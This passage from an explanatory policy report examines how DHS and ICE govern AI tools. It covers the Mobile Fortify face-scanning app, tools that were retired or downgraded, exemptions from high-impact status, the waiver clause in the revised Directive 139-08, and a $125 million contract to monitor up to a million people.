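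ICE was arguably still within OMB's rules, because the April 2026 deadline had not passed. In July the department posted an update that generally filled in the missing sections for its high-impact uses. Even if ICE finished the assessment right after the January inventory, officers had already been using the app for eight months.

ICE wrote that it had not tested the app's matching models itself, because CBP owns them. A model that works well on a traveler standing still at an airport may do worse on someone in a dark parking lot. If the app named the wrong person once in 500 scans (an invented rate), 100,000 scans would produce 200 mistakes.

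According to the advocacy groups, ICE officers could apparently treat a match as settling someone's immigration status even when other evidence contradicted it, whereas CBP checks identity documents at the border when there is a problem with a match. The department had rescinded Directive 026-11, which would have forbidden enforcement based on a match alone. But its January 2025 AI directive, which was still in force, similarly banned using AI as the sole basis for enforcement. The chief AI officer could therefore have cited that rule, but there is no public sign that anyone used it to limit the app.

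The app can also help the person it identifies. Illinois describes a citizen who was walking home from the gym without identification when agents handcuffed him and put him in their car. He told them he was a citizen, and they accepted this after scanning his face, though he needed the app only because they had stopped him.

In 2026 ICE proposed expanding the technology by giving local police a face-scanning app, again with a privacy threshold analysis, according to Biometric Update's *ICE plans to give local police facial recognition app for immigration enforcement*. Illinois's lawsuit asking a federal court to rule against the use of Mobile Fortify in the state was still pending in June 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of Illinois v. Department of Homeland Security* (2026).

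### Tools that the department dropped

ICE did retire some tools around OMB's deadline. One was the Hurricane Score, which rated immigrants from one to five on how likely they were to abscond while their cases were pending. ICE had used it since February 2019 and kept it through several inventories and the 2024 deadline. ICE also retired an AI tool for screening résumés that it had launched only in January 2026, with testing and the impact assessment unfinished.

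The department gave no reason for either, according to FedScoop. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings guessed that the Hurricane Score hadn't helped ICE as intended. The safeguards may have been the deciding factor, since an agency is more likely to drop a tool of doubtful value if keeping it means testing it and offering appeals. If so, the deadline removed tools that nobody would defend. ICE kept Mobile Fortify, which its officers were using heavily.

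Other changes in the July update look more like ways to avoid safeguard requirements. ICE moved a license plate reader that had been operational since September 2025 back to pilot status and deleted its safeguard entries. CBP downgraded an identity app for travelers from high-impact, gave no justification, and erased safeguard information it had already filled in. The Transportation Security Administration, however, upgraded a screening tool to high-impact, which gave it more work.

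OMB lets any appropriate official exempt a use by deciding that it isn't high-impact, but at Homeland Security the chief AI officer reviewed every use and made those decisions, according to the glossary that DHS attached to the inventory. In January 2026 the department had 51 high-impact uses and another 46 that OMB presumes to be high-impact but that the department had exempted, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). Those 46 are about two-fifths of the 110 such exemptions across the government, if the two counts used the same definition.

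One of the 46 is ELITE, a Palantir tool that helps ICE officers extract information from records such as warrants. The department's reason was that the tool only produces addresses in a standard format. That describes the output fairly, but an officer with a wrong address may go to the wrong house. Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, argues that the department's usual defense, that a human reviews what the AI produces, rests on a fallacy. She works for Democracy Forward, which has sued the administration, but she wrote in a personal capacity.

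GAO concluded in February 2026 that the DHS AI inventory contained the required information, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). In October, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) concluded in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that the department and ICE had fallen short of even the administration's own minimal standards. The conclusions may differ partly because GAO was checking required fields, and "in progress" is enough to fill one.

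### Directive 139-08, before and after

Directive 139-08 sets the department's own AI rules and replaced its 2023 AI policy. Officials issued it in the last days of the Biden administration, and the Trump administration left it in force for about 20 months. A revised version took effect in September 2026, and the department quietly released it the next month. FedScoop compared the two versions, and its earlier report, *New DHS AI directive sets prohibited uses, expands acquisition governance*, lists the uses that the original banned.

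| Subject | January 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale monitoring of individuals | Forbidden if unlawful or improper | Still forbidden if improper, with minimal changes to the text |
| Waivers | No general waiver | The chief AI officer may waive any requirement, bans included, if this is consistent with law, regulation and government-wide policy |
| Chief privacy officer's duty | Ensure that AI "does not erode" privacy protections | Ensure that AI "complies" with them |
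| Equity and the environment | Passages on equity, underserved communities and sustainability | Removed or edited |
| Sharing AI | No such instruction | Share code, models and related data across the government, and publish code as open source |

An AI officer can't use the waiver to authorize unlawful monitoring. OMB's rules are government-wide policy, so a waiver of one of its seven safeguards presumably still has to meet OMB's conditions for waivers. Those conditions don't protect the department's own bans. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology objected that the officer could lift a ban without independent review by the privacy or civil rights offices, without telling Congress or the public, and with no expiration date. "A rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule," he said. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center thought that any competent AI officer could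 write a justification that explained away a conflict with other policies.

A waiver clause can make sense because a paperwork rule may not fit an emergency, but a clause for that purpose could have covered procedures and not the bans.

The officer may seldom need the waiver clause for monitoring. The ban covers only "improper" monitoring, so ICE can avoid it by deciding that a project is proper. A waiver would require an official to sign a document allowing something the department calls improper, and few officials would want that on record.

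The privacy officer's new duty is a smaller change on paper but could matter more in daily work. For example, a privacy officer who has to ensure that the Mobile Fortify app "complies" can point to the 2019 assessment and stop there. One who has to ensure that it "does not erode" privacy protections would have to address the fact that citizens could refuse a face scan at the border but can't refuse one on the street.

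However, the old phrase came from the Homeland Security Act, which still makes the privacy officer responsible for assuring that technologies "sustain, and do not erode, privacy protections". The department can't remove that duty by revising a directive, so a privacy officer could still use the stronger standard.

### Monitoring a million people

In the month the revised directive took effect, ICE awarded a contract that may test the ban. Thomson Reuters Special Services won a five-year agreement worth $125 million, according to *TRSS Wins $125M ICE Data Analytics BPA* (Smith, 2026). The company will let ICE continuously monitor up to a million people and look for signs of crime or fraud before it happens. ICE's list of useful data included court and property records, social media posts, and travel and location data.

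ICE had first planned to give the company the work without competition. It dropped that plan in August after feedback from industry, and then received only one offer.

The idea predates the current administration. From September 2020 to March 2025, another company, CACI, ran a monitoring service for ICE that also had to cover a million people and cost about $106 million, according to contract documents described in *ICE awards contested, controversial surveillance contract to Thomson Reuters* (Wilkinson, 2026). So the department was paying for large-scale monitoring when it issued the 2025 ban, and the contract ran for another two months. Either officials thought the service was proper, or they didn't think it used AI, or nobody checked it against the ban.

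Privacy advocates told Wilkinson that research gives little support for predicting who will become a criminal. The department would not discuss its safeguards against misuse, because it does not comment on "law enforcement sensitive methods". ICE later told FedScoop that its use of AI is subject to governance and reporting requirements. The staff of ICE's chief information officer will assess whether any use of AI by the contractor is consistent with the new directive.

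That assessment would come after the award. ICE also did not make clear whether the service uses AI, which an AI officer would want to know before ICE signs a contract. The assessors work for the agency that wants the service, and ICE did not mention a role for the department's chief AI officer or its chief privacy officer. The department may still involve both before the system goes live.

### What outlasted the change of priorities

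The rules the department had written for itself were the easiest to remove. It rescinded the face recognition directive within 25 days of the inauguration, without needing anyone's permission. The older AI directive lasted longer, perhaps because it restricted the department less.

Congress has repealed none of the statutory duties, but the department now does less to meet them. It still has a chief privacy officer and must still do privacy impact assessments, though it relied on a 2019 assessment to cover a new app. The law still requires a civil rights officer with adequate staff, but the department laid off the staff.

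OMB's requirement that agencies stop using noncompliant AI survived because the new White House chose to keep it, and a later OMB director could withdraw it with a memorandum. No other power in this period coincided with ICE dropping tools it had been using. The only formal power that grew was the chief AI officer's power to grant exceptions.

Outsiders who sue have mostly had to rely on statutes. EPIC bases its case largely on the Privacy Act, and Illinois argues that Congress allowed the department to collect biometrics only in narrow circumstances. In their complaints, both cite the rescinded directives mainly as evidence of how much the department's policy has changed.
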